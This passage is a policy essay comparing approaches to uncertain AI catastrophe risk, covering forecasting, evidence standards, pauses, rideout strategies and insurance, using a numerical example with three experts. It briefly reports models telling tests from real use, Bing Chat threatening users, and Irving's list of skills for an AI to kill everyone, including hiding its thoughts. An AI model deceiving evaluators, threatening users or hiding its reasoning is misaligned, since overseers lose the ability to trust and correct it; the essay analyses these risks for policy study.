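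A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions have dangers of their own. The moratorium beats safeguards by 30 units on C's figures, so it would lose that advantage if it raised the chance of a different, equally large catastrophe by three percentage points. They also argue that dangerous systems would fail at small tasks before anyone trusted them with large ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be switched off.

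The first reply is sound, but it requires an estimate of how dangerous restrictions are, which is no easier to justify than an estimate of the danger from AI. The second reply is weaker now that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the 2026 international safety report found. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can also help detect. If they are wrong, a government would learn little about the large tests from a model passing the small ones.

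### In defence of rough probabilities

Defenders of forecasting answer that people still rely on probabilities when they decline to state them. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible", or says that a policy will "likely" increase it, is estimating a probability in words that different people understand differently. They add that a crowd's forecast can be useful even when the event has few close precedents. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

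One success doesn't show that such forecasts are reliable, and this one was about an event only weeks away. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, and object only to using forecasts of extinction in public policy. They also note that people misread numbers as well as words. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

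Numbers do help expose inconsistencies. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled attack will shut down the national power grid at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic could consistently raise the first estimate to one in 10,000 at most. If the sceptic would raise it to one in 1,000, at least one of the original figures was wrong. The sceptic would not have discovered this error by calling both events "very unlikely".

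Forecasters also have to specify which policies their probabilities assume. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is harder for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate how likely an asteroid is to hit if nobody intervenes, but AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so it is unclear what "no intervention" would mean. The three experts in the example all assume no new rules, but real forecasters may each imagine a different response from companies and governments.

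The forecasters' position, stated as a decision rule, is to set a limit on acceptable risk and act when the estimate exceeds it. This rule doesn't make inaction the default, but it doesn't settle the dispute either, because the government would still have to decide how to combine estimates that fall on both sides of the limit.

### How much evidence to demand

Even a government that rejects the probabilities has to decide how much evidence would be enough to regulate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent governments from getting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A clean record can also mislead, as it did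 with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986.

They also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. These examples show that industries can misuse demands for evidence, but the warnings were right in every case, so the examples can't show how often early warnings are wrong or what governments lose by acting on false ones.

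The stronger part of the argument doesn't depend on this history. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A shortage of evidence may justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence and usually cost much less. The paper lists 15 process goals, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

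Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures, including reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, although the two camps disagree about precaution. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system does disastrous harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk "speculative", meaning that research might show it to be zero, and they want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right.

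Neither camp's rule specifies when a government should stop gathering evidence and act. Reporting duties could warn the government if C were right, but they would prevent little harm unless somebody acted on the reports. Casper and colleagues say that a lack of understanding need not be a decisive reason to postpone substantive rules. This position allows earlier action but doesn't specify what would justify it.

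Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, is more worried about it than Narayanan and Kapoor but shares some of their caution about evidence. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares scientific norms to the rules that keep hearsay out of court. Both exclude some good evidence to guard against people's biases and conflicts of interest. This can make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached a rough consensus. But Cotra thinks looser norms would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to well-designed AI rules.

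Scientists may not have 80 years to reach agreement on AI. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial and found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. When it tried to test newer tools, programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they did not want to do their usual work without AI. Cotra still hopes scientists can agree in time to justify serious technical standards, since faster progress also gives them more to study.

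Suppose the government in the example adds no rules until scientists agree on which expert is right. Its average loss is 38.7 units if they agree before the danger arrives and 83.7 if they agree too late. If it requires safeguards immediately, it loses 51.8, so waiting is better only if the chance of timely agreement is above about 71%. Cotra gives no figure for that chance and says only that "we do have a shot".

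Cotra's best defence is that a standard of evidence has to work for every policy, not just for AI. A government that relaxed its standard for one alarming theory would find it harder to refuse the next one. But it could make a narrower exception for temporary, reversible measures against dangers that might arrive before experts agree.

### A pause without a precise estimate

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, does not think the experts will agree in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause in AI development now. The figure is a rough one that reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open, which Irving expects to stay open until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving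 says in the essay that an AI system would need four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination.

In the example, Irving's estimate could be almost four times too high and still favour the moratorium. But open questions don't by themselves imply a 50% risk. Suppose a disaster requires that AI systems become capable enough, that they have dangerous motives, and that people fail to stop them. Someone who gave each of these an even chance, and treated them as independent, would put the risk at 12.5%, the level at which the moratorium and safeguards are tied.

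Irving's position reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's default, because continued development now needs the justification. One reason appears in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview recorded in June 2026. When an experiment produces a weak model, its developers can try again, but they may not be able to undo a serious failure to align a superintelligence. In the interview, Irving wants governments to pursue three kinds of action:

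- defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI persuasion, which any country can build alone
- temporary pauses of at least a few months when a company is about to train a particularly dangerous model
- a longer slowdown or pause that several countries agree on

The first resembles a no-regret measure, and the second is an adaptive plan with a trigger. Only the third is close to the moratorium in the example.

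Irving admits that a pause would mean giving up stronger models that would be better and probably cheaper at many tasks. But he thinks the economy could keep growing for years as people learned to use existing models. The size of the loss from a pause matters more to the dispute than whether the risk is 50% or 20%. If the moratorium meant a loss of 20 units instead of 60, it would be the best policy at any probability above 2.5%, and both B and C would support it. A would still oppose it unless the loss were less than one unit, so the case for a pause doesn't hold across the whole disputed range.

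The choice also depends on whether a pause would work. Even if the probability were 50%, a moratorium would have to prevent more than 60% of the danger to beat safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could do this, because knowledge of how to build powerful models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Irving answers that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially if they agreed. Both may be right, since a small group might manage a short pause but not a long one. That would favour a temporary pause close to a dangerous training run, provided somebody could recognise the right moment.

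### Riding out the race

A strategy from RAND avoids the choice between restricting AI and racing ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that countries will race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) because each expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

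This strategy resembles robust decision making because it doesn't require the US government to choose between A and C. Unlike a coordinated pause, it could also work without a rival's cooperation. But development continues by default, and better defences against another country's weapons would do little to stop an American company from losing control of its own system. The strategy could therefore fail if C is right about that danger.

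LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, proposes a similar approach called "radical optionality". It wants governments to go ahead with policies that make AI safer without hindering innovation much, and to preserve their ability to decide well later. This takes more than waiting, because governments have to build that ability in advance. But the approach helps only if officials learn enough before it is too late to act, and Irving expects they will not.

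### Asking insurers to price a disaster

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter says he wants better estimates from people with money at stake. The US government faced a similar problem with terrorism, where past losses were a poor guide to future ones, and set up a programme that shares the largest losses with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would lose (Carpenter, 2026). Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

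Inventing scenarios is useful because nobody can price a disaster that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis. They say people make it worse by inferring future risks only from past ones. The government can run the exercise before anything has gone wrong, so the exercise doesn't make inaction the default. It also doesn't require anyone to agree with C.

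However, the terrorism exercise estimates how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. The experts in the example already agree that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, so the exercise would not narrow their disagreement. Real experts do disagree about costs, and the exercise might show that a single failure would cause losses at many companies. It is best seen as a way to gather information, and the government would still need a rule for acting on what it learned.

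Selling actual insurance would put a price on the probability too, but insurers find the largest AI risks hard to cover. EconoFact says insurers lack reliable data, and cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that many customers depend on the same few AI models, so one fault could lead all those customers to file claims at once. It still says cover worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

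Catastrophes are harder still, because an insurer cannot pay out more money than it has. If an insurer in the example could pay at most 100 of the 1,000 units, its expected payout on B's figures would be 5 units, and mandatory safeguards would reduce that to 2.5. A developer whose premium fell by only 2.5 units would not choose to spend 10 on safeguards, even though they would reduce the country's expected loss by 25.

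Trout (2024) proposes that the government take the insurer's place and charge developers according to their risk. Developers of models above a training threshold would have to take part. The government could cover much larger losses than an insurer could, and adjust its charges to reward safer behaviour. But Trout accepts that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The government could still charge for that risk in advance, but it would have to set the price itself, which means deciding how far to believe A, B and C.
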